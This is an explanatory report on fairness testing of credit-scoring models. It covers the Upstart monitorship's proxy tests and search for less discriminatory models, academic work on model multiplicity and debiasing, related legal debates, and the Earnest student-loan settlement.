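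information value = (0.57 − 0.43) × ln(0.57 ÷ 0.43) + (0.43 − 0.57) × ln(0.43 ÷ 0.57) = 0.08

When the shares are 65 and 35 percent, the measure is 0.37. The monitor planned to investigate any variable that scored above 0.3, but every variable scored below 0.1 for race and national origin.

Many of Upstart's variables are near-copies of one another, which can hide their importance. The monitor therefore merged them into uncorrelated composites and removed the best predictors of race. It had to remove about 200 composites before the rest predicted race no better than guessing. The information about race is thus weak but spread widely across the inputs, so deleting a handful of variables would not remove it.

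The monitor stressed that its tests did not examine the combinations of inputs that a learned model forms internally, so it could not rule out proxies. It suggested that Upstart keep weighing this risk and consider more readable models.

The test probably misses somewhat less than the monitor's warning implies. A random forest also combines variables, so it could have detected a combination in Upstart's data that strongly identified race. But it could easily miss a pattern that involves only a few of several hundred variables or a small group of applicants. The race labels were also estimates from surnames and addresses, and errors in them would make any model look worse at predicting race. The result is therefore decent evidence that there was no obvious proxy for race, but only weak evidence against a subtle one.

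### Variables that reveal age

The inputs were, however, good predictors of whether a borrower was 62 or over. This is unsurprising, since older people tend to have older accounts. Relman Colfax found several variables with an information value above 0.3, including the year of the applicant's latest degree.

A variable can indicate age and still predict repayment for other reasons. To test for this, the monitor retrained Upstart's model on borrowers under 62, once with the suspect variables and once without, and then did the same for borrowers aged 62 and over. Within either group, a variable can't improve accuracy by indicating whether a borrower is under 62. Removing the suspect variables changed the models' accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount in at least one group, so the monitor concluded that the variables were not solely proxies for age.

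However, the usual definition of a proxy covers variables that predict solely or largely because of a protected trait. A small remaining effect shows that a variable does not predict solely because of the trait, but it may still do so largely because of it. The younger borrowers also range in age from 18 to 61, so graduation year could help prediction within that group by distinguishing 25-year-olds from 55-year-olds. Upstart supplied another comparison, in which one group of suspect variables contributed almost equally to the scores of older and younger applicants.

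The practical risk to older applicants was limited. Applicants aged 62 and over had favorable approval rates and prices in the early 2021 data, and the law allows lenders to favor them. As a precaution, lenders often cap time-related variables, for example by treating every account older than ten years as ten years old. Upstart said it already did this and put the policy in writing after seeing the monitor's results. The monitor recommended lower caps for unconventional variables such as graduation year, and Upstart agreed.

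### The approval gap for Black applicants

For the disparity test, the monitor ran applicants from the first quarter of 2021 through all three stages. It gave everyone the same loan amount and term and applied one large partner bank's limits. It would investigate alternatives if a group's AIR was below 0.90 or its standardized mean difference (SMD) in interest rates was above 0.30.

Black applicants' adverse impact ratio (AIR) was below the 0.90 limit. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their AIR was above the limit. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants were approved at least as often as their comparison groups. Black, Hispanic and female applicants paid higher rates on average, with every standardized mean difference (SMD) below 0.30.

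The gap for Black applicants was still below the limit in the third quarter of 2021 and in Upstart's own figures for the first quarter of 2022. In the third quarter of 2021, the learned model's risk scores also differed by more than the limit before Upstart turned them into prices, so the gap did not arise only in the later stages.

The reports do not give the AIR because of the contract, so a reader can't tell whether it was 0.89 or 0.60. The choice of bank probably made the approval gap look smaller, since this bank had the highest maximum interest rate of any partner. Weighting applicants by estimated race may also have made the gap look smaller, which can happen when approval rates differ by race among people with similar names and addresses.

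A gap beyond the limit is not illegal in itself, and the monitor said that in its experience with other credit models, such a gap for at least one group was not unusual. The monitor assumed that Upstart's model served a legitimate business need and went on to examine alternatives to it.

### Searching for another model

To find alternative models, the monitor used an algorithm to search for combinations of Upstart's variables that reduced the disparity without much loss of accuracy. For each promising combination, the monitor adjusted the training settings, retrained the model and measured accuracy and disparities again. It did this on its own copy of the model, then checked the results in Upstart's system.

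An alternative could not move another group past the 0.90 or 0.30 limits or significantly worsen a gap already beyond them. It also could not become much less accurate for one group than for others, and its overall accuracy could not be "meaningfully worse" than that of Upstart's current model, the baseline.

That last condition required a numerical measure. Upstart measures its models by an undisclosed error metric that reflects both default and early repayment, and for which lower values are better. The company calculates it by cross-validation. It splits past loans at random into equal parts, called folds, trains the model on all but one, and measures the error on the fold left out. It repeats this until each fold has been left out once, then averages the errors.

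The errors differ between folds because some batches of loans are harder to predict. The monitor used this variation to estimate how far the average itself might move by chance. Suppose the errors in five folds are 970, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,030. The average is 1,000. The standard deviation is the square root of (30² + 10² + 0² + 10² + 30²) ÷ 4, or about 22.4. The standard error of the average is:

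22.4 ÷ √5 = 10

These fold errors are invented, but the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for Upstart's real model. If the company repeated the exercise on similar loans, the average error would have a 68 percent chance of falling within 10 points of the reported figure and a 95 percent chance of falling within 20. The monitor called such a range the Uncertainty Interval.

The monitor then argued that Upstart knowingly accepts that a model's error may fall anywhere in this range when it puts the model into use, and that an alternative whose average error is in the same range should therefore count as serving the company's needs equally well. The monitor used the narrower range of 10 points because the objections to it were weaker.

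### Model 2 and Model 4

Most candidate models were too inaccurate or did not narrow the gap. The monitor focused on two that did better and compared each with the baseline.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point range? | Yes | No |
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller still, with every group's AIR at 0.90 or above |
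| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would have gained directly from either model. Its partners would have borne the expected losses and might then have taken their money elsewhere.

The monitor calculated the profit figures by treating the baseline's predictions as the truth, a large assumption that it acknowledged. This makes an alternative wrong by definition whenever it disagrees with the baseline about a borrower. But when the monitor checked predictions for borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, the baseline and both alternatives had predicted too many defaults.

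The monitor also checked whether the alternative models would lead to more loans to people who could not repay. Model 2 predicted default as well as the baseline did at every level of risk, so its extra error probably came from predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but doesn't harm borrowers. Model 4 identified fewer of the borrowers who later defaulted, but it also wrongly flagged fewer of those who repaid.

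All these comparisons also lack the outcomes of rejected applicants, a common gap in lending data. If an earlier version of the model wrongly rejected a group of reliable borrowers, neither the baseline nor the alternatives could learn from the mistake, and the profit calculation left out what lenders could have earned from those borrowers. This gap might make an alternative look worse than it is, but nobody can say by how much without the missing outcomes.

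The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. But it had not checked whether Model 2 predicted risk much less accurately for some groups than for others, a check its own conditions required. Before the monitor finished, Upstart replaced the baseline with a newer version, so the monitor recommended the method instead of the model.

The CFPB also had trouble keeping up with changes to the model. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no action letter* (2022), Upstart told the bureau in April 2022, as its no-action letter required, that it was about to add a significant number of variables. The bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then asked to end the letter early, and the bureau did so in June. Upstart said it wanted to keep its models accurate during a period of economic change, according to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services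 company's request to end no action letter* (2022). The CFPB said at the time that the letter had immunized Upstart from fair-lending charges over its algorithm.

### A test on later loans

Cross-validation tests a model on loans from the same period as its training data, but a lender uses the model on future applicants, and the economy may have changed by then. The monitor therefore ran an experiment to see whether a small difference in accuracy between two models would last. It trained a boosted-tree model with all of Upstart's variables, and an alternative with a smaller disparity for Black borrowers, on about four years of loans made before December 2018. It then compared the two on loans from the first quarter of 2019.

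The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on held-out loans from the original period but only 0.4 points higher on the later loans, where the alternative was more accurate in two of five batches. The monitor took this as support for its view that differences within the interval may not matter in practice.

The experiment had several limitations, most of which the monitor described:

- It used a single boosted-tree model, because Upstart's full model had already trained on the later loans.
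- To decide which variables the alternative should drop, the monitor used data up to early 2021, which included the loans in both tests. Information from the tests thus leaked into the alternative's design. The monitor did not know whether this affected the result, or in which direction.
- The later loans, like the earlier ones, had all gone to approved applicants.
- The comparison covered one pair of models and one quarter. A difference that vanished in early 2019 might have persisted or grown in another year.

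The result shows that an advantage in cross-validation can disappear within months, but not that this usually happens or that it would have happened with Model 2.

### The dispute over "equally good"

Upstart never accepted the interval. It, too, takes chance into account, but it tests two models on identical folds and looks at the difference in each one. The invented errors from before show why the two methods can disagree:

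| Fold | Baseline | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 996 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,035 | 5 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,004.8 | 4.8 |

The alternative model's average error is 4.8 points above the baseline's, well within the monitor's 10-point range. But the alternative is worse in every fold by nearly the same amount, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The fold errors vary mainly because some loans are hard for both models to predict, and subtracting one model's error from the other's removes that shared variation.

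Upstart's method is clearly better for deciding whether one model predicts worse than another on loans like those in the data. A lender whose monthly profit swings by $100,000 for reasons beyond its control would still notice if it lost an extra $48,000 every month. The monitor's range also depends on how Upstart runs the test. The monitor estimated that using at least 15 folds, as Upstart normally does, would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5, which it considered too narrow. Model 2 would still have passed, but only barely. It seems odd for the legal duty to adopt a fairer model to depend on the number of folds.

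However, the paired test can't show whether a difference matters, because with enough data even a trivial loss of accuracy becomes statistically significant. Developers also tune the baseline to do as well as possible on the chosen metric, so a fairer model will often score slightly worse on it. In its final report, Relman Colfax warned that a company that insists on equal performance will rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative model, and that elaborate testing may then be "window-dressing".

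To judge whether the loss in accuracy matters to the business, the monitor pointed to lenders that tolerate a 5 percent drop in an accuracy statistic when they check an ordinary model on new data. It argued that lenders who accept that drop can hardly call it unacceptable in a fairer model. Upstart replied that it is not a traditional bank and depends on investors who care a great deal about accuracy.

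The same argument can help Upstart. The company told the monitor that it typically replaces a model only if the new one lowers the error by at least 1 point, since updates cost money. This suggests that it regards smaller differences as negligible and larger ones as worth paying for. Model 2's 4.8-point difference is well above that threshold, though a gain large enough to justify an update need not be large enough to justify keeping a disparity. Outsiders cannot judge the size of the loss because the public reports give neither the average error nor the formula. The 4.8 points would be about half a percent of an average error of 1,000, but nearly 5 percent of an average error of 100.

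The law does not settle the matter either. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", and some of those have read this to mean comparable rather than identical. The federal housing department declined to use "equally effective" in its 2013 rule. The monitor knew of no court decision about a search like its own. It thought a court would likely accept its approach but conceded that one might side with Upstart or demand that a lender give up even more accuracy.

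Upstart could have run a fuller version of the test on later loans by keeping Model 2, using it to score new applicants alongside the model in use, and comparing both sets of predictions with how borrowers repaid over several quarters. This would have shown whether the 4.8 points persisted, though not how rejected applicants would have repaid.

### What Upstart adopted and declined

The monitorship ended on March 27, 2024. By then, Upstart had accepted most of the recommendations.

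| Recommendation | Upstart's response |
|---|---|
| Test each input as a possible proxy | Adopted |
| Apply lower caps to unconventional variables that reveal age | Adopted |
| Search for alternatives if any group's AIR is below 0.90 | Adopted |
| Reject alternatives that create or worsen serious gaps for other groups | Adopted |
| Accept alternatives within the Uncertainty Interval | Declined |

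Upstart had also improved the disparity tests it runs before every model update and developed its own search method, adversarial debiasing. A second model checks the first model's predictions for disparities, and developers use its output to reduce them during training. Upstart said the method worked well, but the monitor did not verify this. Citing costs, the company planned to use it only if a group's AIR fell below 0.80, or if the gap was serious and the model overestimated that group's risk of default. In other cases between 0.80 and 0.90, it would use an older method. The monitor advised using the new method whenever the AIR was below 0.90.

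These changes commit Upstart to looking for alternatives more often than the four-fifths rule would require, but Upstart kept its own test of accuracy, so it doesn't have to adopt a model like Model 2. The company also proposed a special program, which federal law permits, to offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants. It would identify those applicants by neighborhood. The monitor and the two groups decided they could not endorse the plan or help design it.

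In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), an Upstart executive said the monitor had confirmed that the model did not lead to pricing disparities. But the monitor had found price differences for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all of them below its limit. A lawyer for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund said the outcome showed that regulators needed to give more guidance. Upstart agreed, and joined the monitor and both groups in asking regulators to explain how lenders should search for fairer models and when they should adopt them.

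## Experiments in removing variables and searching for fairer models

Upstart and its monitor disagreed about Upstart's model, and their contract kept most of the figures secret. Researchers have used public and simulated data, where they can publish everything, to study similar questions. They examined whether deleting race and the variables that stand in for it closes the gap between groups, and how often a lender could have built an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

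### Deleting race and its stand-ins

Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, built an imaginary lender from real mortgage applications in Boston. The records showed which applicants lenders had rejected but not who defaulted, so Gillis fitted a model to the rejections, scaled it to match published default rates, and used it to simulate defaults. Gillis then trained a random forest on 2,000 applicants to predict default from more than 40 variables, and applied it to 2,000 others. If Boston's lenders had discriminated, the simulated defaults would reflect that discrimination. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how an algorithm handles correlated variables than of how large the gaps are in real lending.

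The model did not use race, but it still gave minority applicants a higher median risk than white applicants. Gillis then deleted the ten variables that correlated most strongly with race. The gap between the medians narrowed but did not close, and it narrowed partly because the model had less information to tell any two applicants apart.

The remaining variables still contained much of the deleted information. In a separate test, Gillis used the other variables to predict whether an applicant was above or below the area's median age, with an AUC of 0.84, and to predict marital status, with an AUC of 0.90. These were mostly traditional mortgage variables, and a lender with purchase histories or phone data could probably predict these traits more accurately. Gillis also claims that the loan data predict whether an applicant is Black more accurately than zip codes do, but the AUCs printed with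 the claim are 0.79 for the loan data and 0.86 for zip codes, which would mean the opposite.

A stricter approach is to screen every input. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a test that, as Gillis explains it, splits each variable into a part that predicts creditworthiness and a remainder. If the remainder correlates with a protected trait, the lender may not use the variable. Gillis objects that even traditional inputs would probably fail, and that a lender left with few variables would predict less accurately. In the simulation, restricting the random forest to a few traditional inputs lowered its accuracy.

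Gillis proposes that regulators test prices instead, by running a lender's pricing rule on a fixed set of hypothetical borrowers. They would then check whether similar borrowers pay the same and whether the rule widens gaps compared with a baseline. Someone still has to decide which borrowers count as similar. Gillis treats that as a question about who ought to get equal treatment, which cannot be answered with data.

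### How leaving race out can widen a gap

Removing race as an input can even increase a disparity if another variable means different things for different groups. Gillis gives the example of college attendance in a world where ability is equally common in every group but colleges discriminate against minority applicants.

Suppose there are 800 white borrowers and 200 minority borrowers, and half of each group has high ability. Borrowers with high ability default 5 percent of the time and others 15 percent, so the true default rate is 10 percent in both groups. Every white borrower with high ability went to college, but only half of the minority borrowers with high ability did, and nobody else went.

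| | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, minority |
|---|---|---|
| Model without race | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| Model with race | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The model without race gives everyone who did not attend college the same risk, 14.1 percent. Most of those people are white and have low ability, so the figure is too high for minority borrowers in this group, a third of whom have high ability. A model that includes race lowers their predicted risk to 11.7 percent.

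Including race in a model does not always narrow the gap between racial groups. When race itself predicts default, perhaps because employers discriminate, a model that uses it will usually widen the gap. One of Gillis's models predicted lower risk for white borrowers when it had race as an input. A lender has to test a model to find out whether including race will narrow or widen the gap, and using race to set anyone's score is probably illegal in any case.

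### Who gains from a more flexible model

Machine learning can also widen gaps because it separates people more finely. Gillis compared a linear regression on four variables with a random forest on every variable except race, and the forest's predictions were more spread out. With a wider spread, small differences between borrowers lead to larger differences in price.

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted default on real US mortgages with traditional models and with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In their model of the credit market, the switch widened differences in interest rates both between groups and within them. They attributed this mainly to the new models' flexibility and less to their ability to infer a borrower's race from other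 variables. If that is right, a search for hidden proxies for race would miss most of the effect.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found the same pattern in approvals, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Within twelve months, 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted. A logistic regression without any sensitive traits had an AUC of 0.734 and a disparate-impact ratio (another name for the adverse impact ratio, or AIR) of 0.67 for a group defined by ethnicity and social status. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 0.58. The readable logistic regression was fairer than the opaque neural network, but its ratio was still well below the four-fifths mark.

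### Many models with the same accuracy

Many different models can predict equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. It arises because models make mistakes, and two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

Take an invented group of 50 men and 50 women, in which 30 of each would repay a loan. Two models make 20 mistakes each:

| | Model A, men | Model A, women | Model B, men | Model B, women |
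|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Refused, would repay | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Refused, would default | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

With either model, the lender makes 60 loans and 10 of them default, so its profit is the same. But the AIR for women is 0.50 under model A and 1.00 under model B. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer model B and may never find it.

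The room to reduce disparity without losing accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, since those mistakes can be redistributed between groups. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* shows that the size of each group and its repayment rate restrict which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans, and 40 of the men but only 20 of the women would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 60 people, and the AIR is 0.50. Equal approval rates would require at least 20 wrong decisions, which limits accuracy to 80 percent. A model that is 90 percent accurate must leave a gap of at least 20 percentage points in approval rates.

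A lender can make a model fairer without losing accuracy while the model is still making avoidable or badly distributed mistakes. But if the groups really do repay at different rates, making the model fairer must at some point reduce its accuracy. A lender can find out whether it has reached that point only by building other models.

### The argument for a duty to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that multiplicity is a reason to make developers look for less discriminatory alternatives. In the usual three-step analysis of disparate impact, the person suing must produce an alternative, but rarely has the data, the money or the model to do so. Developers already train many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, and could compare the versions' disparities at little extra cost.

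Their legal argument concerns the second step, where the business must justify its practice. They reason that a lender can hardly call a model necessary if reasonable effort would have found another that predicts as well and harms fewer people. Some older employment cases support this reading. After the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show there was no acceptable alternative, and other courts followed. In 1975, the Supreme Court remarked in passing that the worker could show an alternative after the employer had justified its test, and this became the standard order. Congress added disparate impact to the employment statute in 1991 but defined the alternative only by reference to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision that Congress wanted to undo.

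Black and colleagues say that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists, but they do not promise a large improvement. An accurate model leaves few errors to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which change will help most, and a search costs money. Their claim also depends on counting two models as equally accurate if their performance differs by less than some threshold that suits the context. They cite the Upstart monitor's search as proof that multiplicity works in practice, but the monitor's best candidate counted as equally accurate only within an Uncertainty Interval that Upstart rejected. With a threshold of zero, the case for multiplicity in real lending would be weaker.

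### Finding an alternative or proving there is none

The Federal Trade Commission did not find a fairer insurance score in its early search, but it could not show that none existed. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that searches linear models for a fairer one and can sometimes prove that there is none among them. Linear models add up weighted variables and approve anyone whose total is high enough.

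The auditor needs a set of past borrowers with their outcomes and group, plus two figures for the lender's existing model:

- the false negative rate, the share of people who would repay but whom the model refuses
- the false positive rate, the share of people who would default but whom the model approves

The method then searches for the weights that minimize the gap between groups without raising either rate. The researchers usually measured the gap in false negative rates, so a small gap means that creditworthy people in each group have similar chances of approval, though the groups' overall approval rates may still differ.

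The method gives each borrower a marker that is 1 if the model decides wrongly and 0 if it decides correctly. A program called a solver divides the possible weights into regions and discards a region once it can prove that no model in it beats the best one found so far. It tracks the smallest gap it has found and a lower limit on the gap any linear model could achieve. The search ends when the two meet. If no linear model satisfies the conditions, the solver can prove that as well. Faster methods replace the count of mistakes with a smooth approximation, and an auditor who uses one may wrongly conclude that no better model exists.

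The proof covers only linear models on that set of borrowers. A different kind of model or an extra variable might still do better.

### Gains that disappear on new borrowers

Gillis and colleagues tried the method on three public datasets, which covered 10,459 home-equity borrowers, 1,000 German borrowers, and the incomes of 32,561 people. They included income because some lenders use predicted income in their scores. In the German and income data, they compared men with women. In the home-equity data, they compared people with short and long credit files, because a short file often goes along with a protected trait. For each dataset, they audited a logistic regression and a random forest under ordinary conditions, after the lender had tightened its standards, and after repayment rates had fallen, for a total of 18 audits.

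The search found a model with a smaller gap in all 18 cases, and in 14 the solver proved that no linear model could do better. For one model of home-equity borrowers, the gap fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. When tested on borrowers not used in the search, the alternatives still had a smaller gap than the original model in 15 of the 18 cases.

That sounds like strong support for multiplicity, but the new borrowers also show what happened to the lender's side of the bargain. In 16 of the 18 audits, at least one of the two error rates was higher than the original model's, sometimes by only a fraction of a point. The German data give the clearest example:

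| Logistic regression, ordinary conditions | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers used in the search: refused, would repay | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| Borrowers used in the search: approved, would default | 30.5% | 28.8% |
| New borrowers: refused, would repay | 42.4% | 20.9% |
| New borrowers: approved, would default | 34.4% | 62.3% |

The alternative model looked better for everyone on the borrowers used in the search. It used 56 variables to fit only 200 people, so it could match their individual quirks. Among 200 new people, it approved about 30 more who repaid but also about 17 more who defaulted. The researchers used a rule of thumb that a lender needs three good loans to make up for one default, so switching to the alternative would have lost money.

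In the home-equity example, the alternative model cut the gap on new borrowers from 10.2 to 2.3 points and raised each error rate by about one point. Results on the larger datasets were less dramatic. Gillis and colleagues advise lenders to treat an alternative as a reason to rebuild their own model, not as a ready replacement.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain why a less discriminatory model is hard to define. A lender has to choose a rule before it knows applicants' outcomes, while a rule written afterward can easily do better by approving the right people. They conclude that no formula can fully define a less discriminatory model and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on a lender's search for such a model, but find these limits weak and therefore a poor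 excuse for not searching.

### When a lender may stop

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes how a firm can show that it has searched enough for a fairer model, using an estimate of the benefit of searching further. This responds to critics who say a duty to search has no end because one more attempt might always find a better model.

A simple case shows why such an estimate is possible. Suppose a lender retrains its model many times with random variations and keeps the versions that are accurate enough. If the same process produces every model, each is equally likely to have the smallest gap. The chance that the next model has a smaller gap than all n before it is therefore 1 ÷ (n + 1). After 99 models, that chance is 1 percent, and any improvement will probably be small.

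The calculation covers only models made in the same way. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different families of models before exploring variations within one. Otherwise, a lender might retrain a boosted model a thousand times and miss a better logistic regression.

Outsiders have less access to models and data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) considers a plaintiff who is suing an employer without access to the contested model or most of its training data. It proposes building small models, measuring their best trade-offs between accuracy and disparity, and extrapolating to estimate what a model of the contested size could achieve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a better alternative exists.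 The test assumes that none does and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it strongly enough. An alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better on at least one of these measures. This rules out a model that narrows the gap by predicting less accurately for one group. The test may fail to detect an alternative that exists if the auditor has data on too few borrowers.

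Practice is well behind these methods. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), the research group Upturn and its academic partners interviewed 35 people who work in or around fair lending. One lender searched thoroughly for alternative models, but another often skipped disparity tests for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because its staff did not know what they would change. Many participants described their work as preparing justifications that a regulator would accept.

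### Training a model to be fairer

A lender can also build the goal into training instead of choosing among finished models. The simplest way is reweighing, which makes some past borrowers count for more than others:

weight = number expected if group and repayment were unrelated ÷ actual number

Suppose 720 of 800 past borrowers in a larger group repaid, and 140 of 200 in a smaller one. Overall, 86 percent repaid. At that rate the smaller group would have 172 repayers and 28 defaulters, but it had 140 and 60. Each of its repayers therefore gets a weight of 172 ÷ 140 = 1.23 and each defaulter 28 ÷ 60 = 0.47. After the same adjustment to the larger group, both groups appear to repay at 86 percent, and a variable that predicted default only by revealing group membership no longer helps predict it. But the model is now trained on altered data, so if the smaller group's higher default rate continues,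 the model will tend to underestimate that group's risk.

In adversarial debiasing, which Upstart also adopted, the second model tries to guess the applicant's group from the first one's predictions. The first model's training minimizes:

prediction error − λ × the second model's error

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, training pushes the first model more strongly toward scores that reveal nothing about the group, even if they predict default a little less well.

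Alcarva tested reweighing and adversarial debiasing. Reweighing raised the disparate-impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing raised the ratio to 0.84, with an AUC of 0.765. Alcarva concludes that making a model fairer reduces its accuracy less than people assume.

The reweighing result is hard to interpret because Alcarva's abstract does not specify which model's AUC fell by 1.1 points. If it was the neural network's, the AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.781, and the lender kept most of the benefit of machine learning. If it was the logistic regression's, the AUC fell from 0.734 to 0.723, and the fairer model predicts worse than all the others mentioned. The adversarial debiasing model's AUC is 0.027 below the neural network's but 0.031 above the logistic regression's, so a lender that replaced logistic regression with this model would improve both accuracy and fairness.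 Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but neither reaches the 0.90 that the Upstart monitor used.

### Whether searching with race data is itself discrimination

All these methods require the lender to know or estimate applicants' race. Critics can therefore object that a lender who picks a model because of its racial results is treating people differently by race. They can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because it feared the results would have a disparate impact.

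The strength of the objection depends on the stage at which race is used. Alcarva also tested reject-option adjustment, which changes borderline decisions in favor of the disadvantaged group. The lender then has to check each applicant's group before deciding, and two people with identical records can get different decisions. That is close to the standard definition of disparate treatment. Reweighing and adversarial debiasing use race only in training, and the finished model can run without it. A search among ordinary models uses race only to compare their results, so two applicants who differ only in race get the same score, whichever model the lender picks.

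A lender that searches for a fairer model before launching one also takes nothing away from anyone, whereas the firefighters had already sat the exam. This is a good argument, but it may not convince an applicant whom the old model would have approved and the new one refuses.

Legal scholars disagree even about models that use race directly. Gillis cites Deborah Hellman, who argues that determining which inputs are predictive separately for each group may not be disparate treatment, and Jason Bent, who thinks voluntary "algorithmic affirmative action" should still be legal after *Ricci*. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) cites Sonja Starr, who argues that explicitly racialized algorithms are illegal. If Hellman and Bent are right, a search that uses race only for testing should carry even less legal risk.

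### Weighing equal approvals against equal accuracy

A search based only on approval rates can also pick a bad model. *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) describes a hypothetical scoring machine that has no data on many members of one group and approves them by a weighted coin flip.

Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each contain 60 people who would repay a loan. For the first group, the model has good data and approves 60 people, 54 of whom repay. For the second, it has no useful data and approves 60 people at random, about 36 of whom repay. The approval rates are equal, so the AIR is 1.00, but a creditworthy person has a 90 percent chance of getting a loan in the first group and a 60 percent chance in the second. The second group also has about 24 defaults, compared with 6 in the first. Lenders don't approve applicants at random, but credit files are often shorter and less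 informative for minority applicants, which has a similar effect.

Caro and Nelson propose that lenders limit the gaps between groups in both approval rates and accuracy. The two gaps together would have to stay within a limit that depends on how well the model performs overall, and a lender that stayed within it would be safe from liability. They chose a combined limit because a lender usually can't eliminate both gaps when the groups repay at different rates. Caro and colleagues point out that better data on a minority group may even widen the approval gap while helping the lender find the members of that group who would repay.

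The proposal leaves regulators to decide how much each gap should count, and a lender would prefer whichever weighting favors its existing model. The proposal also depends on knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Caro and Nelson suggest estimating this from their other loans or from loans that competitors made to them. They also suggest a lottery, run as part of a regulator's examination, in which the lender approves some applicants it would normally reject. A lottery would give the most direct evidence, but some applicants approved this way would end up with debts they could not repay.

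## The Earnest student-loan settlement and the end of the federal effects test

A lender has to test a model for disparities before it can look for a fairer one. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a private student lender the state had accused of failing to run such tests. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and the terms. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court weighed the evidence because the two sides settled.

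Much of the state's case relied on disparate impact. The federal government had begun to abandon that theory in April 2025, and a year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from the main credit regulation.

### A college's default rate in a scorecard

Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard. The company's staff chose the variables and weights based on their own ideas about what would predict default. Applicants with higher scores got better rates. Until September 13, 2017, the score included the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, a federal measure of how often its former students default on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this variable was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms.

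A college's default rate can be a poor guide to whether an individual graduate will repay a loan. Suppose that, at every college, 4 percent of graduates and 20 percent of dropouts default. A college where half the borrowers drop out has a default rate of 12 percent, and one where a tenth drop out has a rate of 5.6 percent. A lender that scores graduates by these rates penalizes those from the first college, although they are as likely to repay as those from the second. Real default rates may still contain useful information, for example about graduates' earnings, but a lender has to check this against repayment records. According to the attorney general, Earnest had no firm procedure for deciding whether its variables predicted default.

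Earnest's staff had put the variable in the scorecard themselves and could read its weight, so it was not hidden in an opaque model. But they could not learn its effect on each racial group without comparing outcomes, which the state alleged they never did. The settlement document does not include approval rates or the size of any gap between groups.

### Decisions before and after the score

Until June 30, 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green-card holders, before scoring them and without considering whether they could repay. Federal credit law protects national origin but not immigration status, so the attorney general argued that the rule risked a disparate outcome by national origin.

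An audit of the score alone would miss the effect of a rule that rejects applicants who are neither citizens nor green-card holders. Suppose the rule rejects 30 of 100 applicants in one national-origin group and none of the 100 in a second group. The lender then uses the score to approve 60 percent of the remaining applicants in each group. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) for the score alone is 1.00. Over the whole process, the lender approves 42 people in the first group and 60 in the second, for an AIR of 0.70.

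Until 2018, underwriters could also override the model's recommendations on approval and price. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but in practice underwriters decided for themselves and had no set way to record their reasons. They had a five-page list of factors, with no guidance on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. The attorney general said some applicants with similar finances got different results, and cited internal messages in which staff discussed individual underwriters' biases.

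Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. A model built this way reflects whom the lender favored in the past, which may differ from who repays. If underwriters gave lawyers discounts that lawyers' repayment records did not justify, the model would be trained to reproduce those discounts.

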